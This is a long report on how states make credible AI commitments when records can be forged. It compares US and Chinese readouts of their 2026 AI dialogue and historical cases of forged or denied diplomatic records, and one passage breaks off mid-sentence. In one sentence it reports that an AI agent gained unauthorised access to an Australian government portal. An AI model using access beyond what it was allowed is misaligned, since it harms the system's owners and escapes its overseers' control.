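# Credible commitments between states on AI when records of agreements can be forged

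## What makes a promise between states credible, and what does a record add?

A credible commitment is a promise that other parties expect the promiser to keep. Political scientists and economists use the term for treaties, alliances, threats and reassurances, and governments now make promises about artificial intelligence too. On 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China each announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Huizhong Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* for the Associated Press. These commitments are credible if each government expects the other to use the channel.

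Most people learn of promises between states only through records. A record is anything offered as proof of what two sides agreed, such as a signed text, minutes, a press statement, a recording or a message. Software can now imitate voices, faces and official documents cheaply, so a forger can fake a promise or a breach. Because forgery is possible, a government can also dismiss a genuine record of its own promise as a fake. Whether a government made a promise and whether it is keeping it are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own answer.

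### Promises without an enforcer

A company that breaks a contract can expect a court to order it to pay, but states rarely face anything similar. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute only between states that have consented, whether by treaty, for a single case, or through a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. Iceland filed such a declaration in February 2026, bringing the number in force to seventy-five, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. The UN has 193 members. A declaration applies only towards other states that have filed one, and a state can weaken its own with reservations. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) describes how Canada narrowed its declaration in August 2023, partly by requiring at least six months' written notice before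 another state sues. The UN Treaty Collection lists no declaration by China, and the United States ended its own in 1986.

A promise between states usually has to be believable for some reason other than enforcement by a court. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI. They define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and call it credible if adversaries believe the pledger will uphold it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. Game theorists also require that the belief rest on the fact that keeping the promise will still be the rational choice when the time comes. Patell and Guest allow that governments may in practice believe promises that fail this stricter test.

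Sometimes keeping a promise is in the interest of the state that made it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) names air traffic control guidelines as one of the very few kinds of agreement that may largely enforce themselves. In most other cases, each side would gain by cheating while the other complied, but both would lose if both cheated. Game theorists call this a Prisoners' Dilemma.

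Fear of retaliation can sustain such a deal. In Fearon's example, each power leaves the other's spy satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it attacks. This works only if the victim notices the breach and both governments care enough about their future dealings for the threat to deter them. Fearon adds that the longer two governments expect to live with an agreement, the easier it is to enforce, but the harder they will bargain over its terms, since a slightly better clause benefits a government for years.

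### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can also make its own promise hard to break. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state gains credibility by making it impossible, or far too damaging, to go back on its word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands creates a penalty that applies only if the leader later breaks the commitment. This is usually an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a known promise. A leader who sinks costs bears them at the start, whatever happens afterwards, as when a government mobilises troops.

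Suppose a government spends an amount of money *k* on making a promise, would gain *g* by breaking it, and would face an audience cost *c* for doing so. Keeping the promise leaves the government with −*k*, and breaking it leaves it with *g* − *c* − *k*. Because *k* appears in both, the government keeps its word when *c* is larger than *g*, however much it has already spent. Tying hands changes this decision by raising *c*, whereas sinking costs can only reveal what kind of government is paying. If an honest government values being believed at more than *k*, and a dishonest one values it at less, only the honest one will pay.

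The US–Chinese incident channel is an example of tying hands. Both governments announced it publicly, so either would have to explain itself if it dropped the plan. The penalty would probably be small. Wu describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail, and few people can punish a leader for breaking a promise whose terms are unclear. A date makes a promise easier to check, and the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

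An October 2023 policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives large investments in facilities for testing and evaluating AI systems as an example of sunk costs. A government that builds an expensive test centre shows that it takes testing seriously enough to pay for it. The brief also covers costs that a government pays in instalments, and costs that it pays at the outset but can recover through its later conduct.

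In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Both results depend on the model's assumptions. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops does both things at once, because it costs money and improves the odds of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) compares audience costs with deliberate spending by a state that can fix its signalling plan in advance. Audience costs still do better if they are large enough, but spending does better if they are too small to stop bluffing.

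These models mostly concern threats to fight. An AI agreement is more often a promise to hold back, and Patell and Guest find both spending and audience costs weaker as signals there. The hardest case they consider is a state on course for an AI lead so large that it could dominate everyone else. A state that secretly meant to use that lead would gain even more from calming its rivals than an honest state would, so it would match whatever the honest state spent, and the spending would reveal nothing. Audience costs may be weak because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seems to benefit them, and a dominant state may no longer care what other governments think. Patell and Guest still give audience costs some weight, and they expect less demanding cases, in which rivals are unsure what AI can do, to be easier. They class private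 assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing and so prove little.

### Where the record comes in

These ways of making a promise believable depend on records to different degrees. An agreement that serves both sides needs a text mainly so that everyone follows the same rules. A sunk cost leaves its own evidence, such as a test centre that foreign officials can ask to visit. Two governments that threaten to retaliate against each other can rely on their own memories, but they will want a text if they hope to persuade third countries that the retaliation was a response rather than an unprovoked attack.

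Tying hands depends almost entirely on the record. Voters, allies and legislators cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise unless they know that the leader made it and roughly what it said. Escrow, one of the mechanisms that Patell and Guest consider more promising, depends on the record in the same way. A state deposits assets and forfeits them if it breaks its word, so whoever holds the assets must be able to establish what the conditions for returning them are.

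To help make a promise credible, a record has to show what the government promised, who made the promise and with what authority, when they made it, and whether anyone has changed the text since. Archivists have long dealt with these questions. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record*, a trusted record must be what it purports to be, from the purported sender and at the purported time; its contents must be a full and accurate account; it must be complete and unaltered; and people must be able to find and read it. This report calls two of these requirements attribution and integrity. Attribution means knowing which person or government a record comes from, and that they had the authority to give it. Integrity means knowing that nobody has altered the record since its author made it.

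Authority is easy to overlook, but a genuine recording of a deputy minister promising to halt a training run proves little if the deputy minister had no power to make that promise. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* cites the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, who defines a document as "diplomatically authentic" if it follows the practice of its time and place and carries the signatures of the people competent to create it. Dates also matter, because an official may have signed before taking office or after leaving it, and a text from May may have replaced one from March.

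A document can meet Duranti's test and still be false, and she uses a separate term, historical authenticity, for documents that attest to events that really took place. *What is an authentic record in the traditional environment*, from the InterPARES research project on the preservation of records, calls a record reliable if its content can be trusted and authentic if its provenance can be believed. An authentic record therefore proves that a government made a promise, but not that it meant the promise or is keeping it. If a state signs a pledge not to train AI systems above a certain size and then secretly trains one, the signed pledge is still authentic. To catch the cheating, the other side needs inspectors, sensors or informants, and their reports are also records that could be forged.

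### Whom a forgery can mislead

A forged record of a past agreement can mislead mainly people who did not take part in the negotiations. Two governments that negotiated a deal already know what they agreed. They may disagree about what a clause means, but a forged version will not fool their negotiators. A forged new message in the other government's name could fool them, because they have no memory to check it against.

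New governments are among the most exposed to missing or forged records. In 2009 Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, had to answer claims that the previous administration had reached informal understandings with Israel. A State Department email published by The Black Vault (2017), an online archive of released government documents, includes a transcript of her answer. She said that the outgoing administration had handed over its negotiating record and that "There is no memorialization of any informal and oral agreements." She acknowledged that people said such agreements existed, but said that if they did, they had not become part of the US government's official position. The case involved no forgery, but it shows how completely a new government may depend on the file it inherits. It can disown a real understanding that was never recorded, and it might honour an invented one if the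 file contains a false paper. Patell and Guest raise the related worry that a sincere promise may have no supporters a few years later, because governments change their personnel and officials change their minds.

Even within a serving government, very few people may know what a leader promised. President Trump met President Putin in Helsinki in July 2018 with only his interpreter and no aides or note-takers (Goldgeier 2019, *There are no notes on Trump's meeting with Putin*). In January 2019, the Washington Post reported (in an article also carried by the Press Herald) that, according to US officials, there was no detailed record, even in classified files, of the two presidents' face-to-face talks at five locations over two years. After a 2017 meeting in Hamburg, a White House adviser and a State Department official asked the interpreter for more detail than the Secretary of State's summary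 gave, and learned of the limits Trump had imposed. Trump denied trying to conceal the conversations, according to WHYY's *Trump, following explosive news reports, denies he worked for Russia*. Whatever the reason for the lack of records, it would leave officials with little evidence to refute a forged transcript.

Outside the executive, the list is longer:

- Allies have to judge whether a partner has traded away their interests in a side deal.
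- Legislatures approve treaties and vote the money to carry them out.
- The public supplies much of the audience cost.
- Courts, in the cases that do reach them, have to decide what the parties agreed from the evidence before them.

A government can make a promise credible by tying its hands, which means promising in front of people who would punish it for breaking its word. A forger can therefore weaken the promise by deceiving those people, without deceiving either government.

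### Two ways to go wrong

Anyone who judges a record can err by accepting a forgery or by rejecting a genuine record. A government makes a false denial when it calls a genuine record a forgery to avoid being held to it, hoping that others will reject the record. The liar's dividend is the benefit such a government gains because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

Accepting fewer forgeries can easily mean rejecting more genuine records, and vice versa. Suppose officials receive 1,000 records, ten of them forged, and use a check that catches nine of the forgeries but also rejects 5 per cent of the genuine records, or about fifty. If they tighten the check to catch the tenth forgery, they will usually reject more genuine records as well. The rarer forgeries are, the more genuine records officials will reject for each forgery they catch.

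Experiments with ordinary news claims have found the same pattern. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw either an existing or revised version of one of these measures, or none, and then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. Almost all the measures reduced belief in the false claims, and in the United States and Poland they also reduced belief in the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. In the United States, the team asked again a week later and found that every effect had disappeared. A single warning therefore probably does little lasting harm, but the study did not test the effect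 of years of warnings.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake video of someone admitting guilt. The video still influenced viewers' judgments of the person's guilt when the researchers had told them in advance that it was fake, even if they believed the warning. A general warning that deepfakes exist made viewers less inclined to think the person guilty, but no more likely to identify the video as fake. If general warnings have the same effect on genuine recordings, they make people less inclined to believe real evidence without helping them spot forgeries.

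Rejecting genuine records can also do harm. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different levels of hearing judge deepfakes, deaf participants rejected one in three genuine clips. The study treats excessive scepticism as a security risk because people who depend on captioned or interpreted video may dismiss real messages, including clinical instructions. It recommends defences that reduce both false acceptance and false rejection.

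People can learn to spot fakes, at least in pictures, without becoming more suspicious of everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short forms of training, including written tips, example images and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The training improved people's ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points, while their trust in real ones held up.

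Cryptography offers another way to tell genuine records from forged ones, without relying on how a record looks or sounds. A hash is a short fixed-length number computed from a file. With the methods in the hash standard of NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different number. A digital signature is a number made from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes how signatures can be used to detect changes, identify the signer and prove to a third party who signed. Neither a hash nor a signature can show that the signer had the authority to make the promise.

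## What records do today's AI commitments leave?

Governments have recorded their promises about AI in forms ranging from a treaty in an archive to an answer in a television interview. These records differ in how much a forger would have to fabricate to invent such a promise, and in how much a government would have to explain away to disown one. Ranking them on this basis shows only how well a promise can be proved, which may not match how strong or important it is.

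### Texts that several parties sign

The best-recorded promise about AI is probably the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. As the treaty's depositary, the Council's Secretary General keeps the single original, in English and French, in the Council's archives, sends certified copies to the governments concerned, and tells the parties about signatures and changes. The Council's Treaty Office publishes a dated list of signatures and ratifications.

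A forger who wanted to add a clause would have to change the original and replace the certified copies in dozens of foreign ministries. Faking a signature would mean altering the Treaty Office's list and convincing the other signatories that another government had signed. A state that wanted to deny signing would face the same obstacles and would also have to explain its own press releases.

Signing does not yet oblige a state to carry the convention out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have formally consented to be bound. No signatory had ratified it by mid-2025. Anyone can check the latest count on the Treaty Office's list, but most AI promises have no comparable public list.

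The convention covers little of what rival powers most want from each other. China took no part in drafting it. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Parties that disagree about its meaning are to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, so neither can take the other to court without further consent.

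A signed declaration usually has no depositary, but it has many witnesses. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. All sixteen signatories have copies of the real text, so they could expose an altered version, and if one of them denied signing, the other fifteen could contradict it.

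A signatory of the Paris Call would seldom need to deny having signed. The signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that skipped a test could admit that it had signed and say the test was not appropriate.

The United States and China both endorsed a call to action on military AI in The Hague in February 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI that November. Dozens of other governments joined them, and the language was general. The two countries reached more specific understandings with each other in 2026, but the public has had to rely on what each government published separately.

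### Two accounts of one agreement

In diplomacy, a readout is one government's published account of a meeting. The other side has not agreed to its contents. When both governments publish readouts, readers can compare them.

Late in the evening of 25 September 2026, Washington time, the US government released a fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version followed the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two passages on AI next to each other. They differ as follows:

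| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether the talks exist yet | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The rest of the wording is almost identical. In both versions the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel". Two press offices working separately would be unlikely to choose the same phrases in the same order, so negotiators probably agreed on the sentences, and each government then put in its own vocabulary.

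A common text may therefore exist, even if neither side has released one. Mark (2026), in *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper*, a short blog post citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that such a framework followed talks in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. A headline on an investment blog is weak evidence, and "on paper" could mean anything from initialled minutes to an American draft. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed no signed AI document among the results of the visit. It did report that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the two governments evidently can plan a formal text when they want one.

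One of the more important differences is what each government calls the technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list has no such item, and its use of "AI" throughout contradicts the White House's claim. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while engineers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the system involved was only AI, but the US would struggle to make that argument because it has treated the terms as equivalent.

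A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. A meeting in late November would have met the Chinese deadline, but the American one only if "by November" includes November itself. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts a speech in New York on 10 November in which Bessent still described the exchange as upcoming. He said the summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention a session of the dialogue, so it does not show whether the governments met either date.

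The largest gap in both September texts is the one Berkowitz pointed out, that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Neither text would support a Chinese official's claim that Washington should have reported a similar case.

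The two texts are, however, fairly strong proof that the governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel. To invent the agreement, a forger would have had to plant matching pages on both governments' websites without either press office noticing. A government that wanted to disown it would have to explain its own page, the other government's page and everything its officials said afterwards. By 28 September, three days after the visit ended, China had also publicly called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

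Adding a false promise to a real list would be easier than inventing the whole list. Beijing made this a little harder by numbering its points and putting the number eight in the title, so a ninth point would look odd. But each government controls its own page. The Chinese page shows when it was last updated but not what changed, so a reader who suspects an edit needs an earlier copy to check.

Before the September summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated terms. They wanted it to focus on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to exclude export controls. Talks of that kind need little documentation because neither side promises much. An alert channel needs more, because each government has to know what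 it can expect the other to report.

### When only one side mentions a promise

The September readouts were unusually similar. After earlier talks on AI, American and Chinese officials issued no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". An outsider could learn little more from these descriptions than that the talks had taken place and neither side had walked out.

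In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

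There was evidence of the agreement beyond the fact sheet, which on its own might have led a reader to conclude that Beijing had made the agreement up. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Bessent had called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. Four months later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

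When a government's public statement leaves out a promise, this is weak evidence that the promise is false, because press offices omit things for many reasons, including to make room for other topics such as aircraft and soybeans. But the omission makes the promise easier to disown, because the government has no published words of its own about the promise to explain away.

### Shenzhen and Lima

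The most consequential AI promise of the year, a limit on military AI, has the poorest record. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to the limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length.

His wording shifted as he spoke. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an AI system picked the targets for a drone raid too small to count as a major operation, the first version would require a person to take part, but the last would not. None of the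 three versions defines what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but may have little control over it.

The Chinese readout, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should talk to each other more, guard against the dangers AI poses to security and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This is Xi's own proposal, and it does not mention military decisions. The readout's paragraph on what the two sides agreed says that they will draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but does not mention AI. The state news agency's separate account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),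 records the same plan.

On the same day and in the same city, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint text that was an obvious place to record a military promise about AI, but none of its four points concerns AI. The points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The three presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks. Perhaps Putin would not accept a point on AI, or perhaps nobody proposed one.

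Bessent may still have been right. He had led the AI talks with China, and in his New York speech before the summit he had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Washington's silence in May also shows how much a readout can leave out. But the Chinese drafters included a sentence on human control of AI, and a joint promise about military decisions would have fitted naturally beside it. Most likely, the presidents talked about human control in general terms, and Bessent described the conversation as a firmer commitment than Beijing was willing to publish. AsiaOne's story quotes no Chinese official or White House document in support of his account, and his interview appears to be the only public evidence for the promise.

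A forger could invent further evidence with just a short audio clip of a second official confirming the deal, or a page of an interpreter's notes. No agreed text exists to contradict either. A government that wanted to escape the promise could do so without a false denial. Beijing could accept that the interview is genuine and say that Bessent had misunderstood. Washington could say that its Treasury Secretary had been speaking loosely about a matter for the military.

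Eight days short of...

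## What have forged and falsely denied records done to diplomacy?

People forged diplomatic records and disowned genuine ones long before AI, and five cases left enough evidence to compare. The Zinoviev letter of 1924 was probably a forgery. The papers on a supposed sale of uranium to Iraq and the quotations that appeared on Qatar's state news site in 2017 were certainly forged. The Zimmermann telegram of 1917 and the secret protocol to the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 were genuine, but many Americans thought the telegram was fake, and Moscow denied for four decades that the protocol existed.

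### The Zinoviev letter

On 8 August 1924 Britain's first Labour government, led by Ramsay MacDonald, signed treaties with the Soviet Union. The treaties still needed ratification when a letter surfaced in the name of Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), the Soviet propaganda organisation. According to The Spectator's *Fraud and forgery*, the writer told British communists to incite insurrection in the armed forces and among munitions workers while publicly supporting ratification and a large loan to Russia. Anyone who believed the letter had reason to see the treaties as cover for a revolution.

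On 2 October, the Riga station of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service sent London a translation of a letter attributed to Zinoviev, and the Foreign Office had a copy by 10 October. On 25 October, four days before a general election that the Conservatives won, the Daily Mail ran the story as a "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". The University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* records that Zinoviev called the letter a crude forgery in a telegram that reached Britain's Trades Union Congress on 26 October.

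The Soviet envoy in London, Christian Rakovsky, then objected to the letter's style, saying that the Comintern never called itself the "Third Communist International" and that Zinoviev never signed with the title used in the letter. Austen Chamberlain, the new foreign secretary, answered that official publications and the Soviet press disproved both points, according to a cable of 22 November in Papers Past's *Turned Down*. He added that his government had no doubt the letter was authentic.

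Chamberlain had weak grounds for his confidence in the Zinoviev letter. On 4 November a committee of MacDonald's outgoing ministers had reported that no official had seen the original and that they could not reach a conclusion (The National Archives, *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter*). A second committee, which Chamberlain chaired, reported to the Cabinet only orally. The list of documents in FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business* suggests that British intelligence received a Russian text on 12 December, about three weeks after Chamberlain had vouched for the letter.

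Nobody has proved who wrote the Zinoviev Letter. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office who investigated it for the government in the late 1990s, says in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* that the truth is unlikely to emerge now. Not Even Past, a history website, reports that declassified British and Soviet papers mostly point to a forgery and suggest that anti-communist Russian émigrés in Latvia supplied it.

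Chamberlain refused to submit the treaties for ratification. In March 1925 a member of Parliament asked what the government's objections were, and he replied that there was no point in discussing treaties "rejected as a whole" (Hansard (1925)). But in December 1929, with Labour back in office, the two governments exchanged notes confirming the pledge on propaganda in article 16 of the unratified treaty (UK Foreign Office (1930)).

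Labour's newspaper, the Daily Herald, called the letter a fraud that had won the election. Bennett disagrees that it decided the result, because Labour gained a million votes on the previous year and the Conservatives, who had been divided over free trade in 1923, had reunited and "were always going to win". She is probably right, and a Conservative government would have had its own reasons to reject the treaties, so the letter probably did not cause their rejection either. Chamberlain told Rakovsky that Britain's complaint was about Soviet propaganda in general, of which the letter was only "a fair specimen". The letter did give him a justification, and Labour politicians still bring it up as a grievance.

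### The Niger uranium papers

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain argued that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear weapons programme, partly on the grounds that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. A set of forged papers seemed to prove that the two countries had made a deal between 1999 and 2001. The papers helped the governments that wanted a war, whether or not those governments knew they were false.

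The CIA's internal memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (11 March 2003) says that a foreign government gave the papers to the United States, which passed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February with a warning that it had concerns about their veracity. The IAEA's inspectors obtained real correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the papers, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Bahrain had used similar comparisons in the 1990s to challenge documents that Qatar filed at the International Court of Justice.

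The papers were poor forgeries. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that one letter carried a "childlike" signature that was plainly not that of Niger's president, Tandja Mamadou. Another, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a military government from the 1980s, and its supposed signatory had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". "We fell for it," one US official admitted, according to Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003).

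The IAEA took at most five weeks to reach its finding. Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA said in a memo that it did not dispute the finding. The invasion began on 20 March, thirteen days after he spoke.

The Niger papers were exposed as forgeries before the war began, but this made no visible difference. Historians still argue over when President Bush decided on war and how much the evidence on weapons mattered to him, but the events of 7 March suggest that Washington's case did not depend on the papers. ElBaradei also rejected the American claim that Iraq had wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, repeated that claim to the Security Council the same day. A government that kept using one piece of evidence after the inspectors had dismissed it would probably not have changed course because it lost another. The papers may have mattered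 more earlier, when politicians and voters were making up their minds, but the evidence of their effect then is much harder to weigh.

### The emir's quotations

In the early hours of 24 May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks attributed to Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website and Twitter feed of the state news agency. The remarks praised Hamas and called Iran an "Islamic power", according to Gulf Times' *UAE arranged for hacking of Qatar govt sites*. They were especially damaging because Qatar's neighbours already accused it of backing terrorism and being too close to Iran.

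Qatar said that within 45 minutes it had sent out alerts calling the story a hoax, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. The other Gulf states rejected the explanation. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt blocked Qatari media, and on 5 June they cut ties with Qatar, which depended on imports by land and sea to feed its 2.7 million people. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

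Readers could tell little from the text about whether it was genuine, because it had appeared exactly where a real statement would have. Only people who could examine the agency's computers had a good chance of finding out what had happened. An FBI team went to Doha, and on 6 June, a day after the diplomatic break, CNN reported that US investigators blamed Russian hackers (Snopes, 2017).

On 16 July the Washington Post reported, citing US intelligence officials, that the UAE had arranged the hack. The UAE's minister Anwar Gargash said this was "not true" (DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017)). The Guardian had reported that the FBI blamed freelance Russian hackers. Starr FM's *UAE denies hacking Qatar News Agency* (2017) reports that the American officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it, so the two accounts could both be true.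 Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, but Qatar declared that the Post's article "unequivocally proves" the hack had taken place.

Qatar also called the quotations a pretext for the blockade, and this argument is stronger. The four governments justified the break by citing Qatar's alleged support for terrorism and its relations with Iran, complaints that did not depend on one speech. They cut ties twelve days after Qatar had disowned the remarks, without waiting for an investigation. If the Post's sources were right, one of the four had itself commissioned the quotations.

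Qatar truthfully denied that the emir had spoken those words, but a government making a false denial would have said the same thing just as quickly. Qatar's neighbours could treat the true denial as a lie with no obvious consequences for themselves. Any government that is the victim of a forgery could face the same problem.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In 1917, Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, had an opportunity to deny a genuine record that had embarrassed him. Much of the public was ready to believe it was fake.

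In January Zimmermann had sent a coded message through the German embassy in Washington to his representative in Mexico. Germany was about to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which might bring the United States into the First World War. Zimmermann proposed that, if it did, Mexico would ally with Germany and receive Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers read the message. Britain wanted the United States in the war, which gave it an obvious reason to publicise the message and would also have given it a motive to forge one.

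American officials could check the telegram in ways the public could not. Its coded text was in the files of an American telegraph company, and on 19 February the British shared it with staff of the US embassy in London, who decoded it and confirmed that it was real, according to Constituting America's *Germany Admits to Authoring the Zimmermann Telegram, America Enters World War I*. But Washington could not explain this without revealing that Britain was reading other countries' telegrams. It agreed to present the message as an American intercept, as *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* relates. The telegram appeared in newspapers on 1 March with this false account of its source.

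Most Americans took the Zimmermann telegram for Allied propaganda, according to 1914-1918-online's *Zimmermann Telegram* (2014). Nobody polled them, so "most" is a historian's estimate, but some congressmen also suspected a hoax. Zimmermann could have used these doubts to deny a genuine message, an advantage now called the liar's dividend. Washington would then have had to choose between leaving the doubts in place and exposing Britain's codebreakers. Instead, he told reporters on 3 March 1917, "I cannot deny it. It is true." He confirmed the text again in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, on 29 March, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

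The telegram was one of several causes of that decision. German submarines were already threatening American shipping and would have continued to whatever the public thought of the message. According to 1914-1918-online, the telegram helped change opinion and prepare the country for war, which seems a fair estimate. Zimmermann's confession settled the question of authenticity for nearly everyone within two days, but *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (History of Government blog, 2017) notes that some people still doubt the telegram was authentic.

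### The protocol that Moscow denied

Unlike Zimmermann, the Soviet government denied a genuine record, and the denial worked for a long time. On 23 August 1939 the Soviet and German foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a non-aggression treaty in Moscow. In a secret protocol they also divided Poland, Romania, the Baltic states and Finland into spheres of influence. Moscow annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and maintained afterwards that they had joined willingly. That claim was hard to reconcile with the protocol, so Soviet leaders had a lasting reason to deny that the protocol existed.

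The German original burned in an air raid on Berlin in March 1944, but Ribbentrop had already ordered microfilm copies. Karl von Loesch, a Foreign Ministry official, had orders to destroy the microfilms but handed them to an Anglo-American search team in April 1945. According to the historian Boris Khavkin's *К истории публикации советских текстов советско-германских секретных документов 1939-1941 гг* (2007), the US State Department published the text in 1948, and Moscow responded with a pamphlet called *Falsifiers of History*, which Stalin edited himself.

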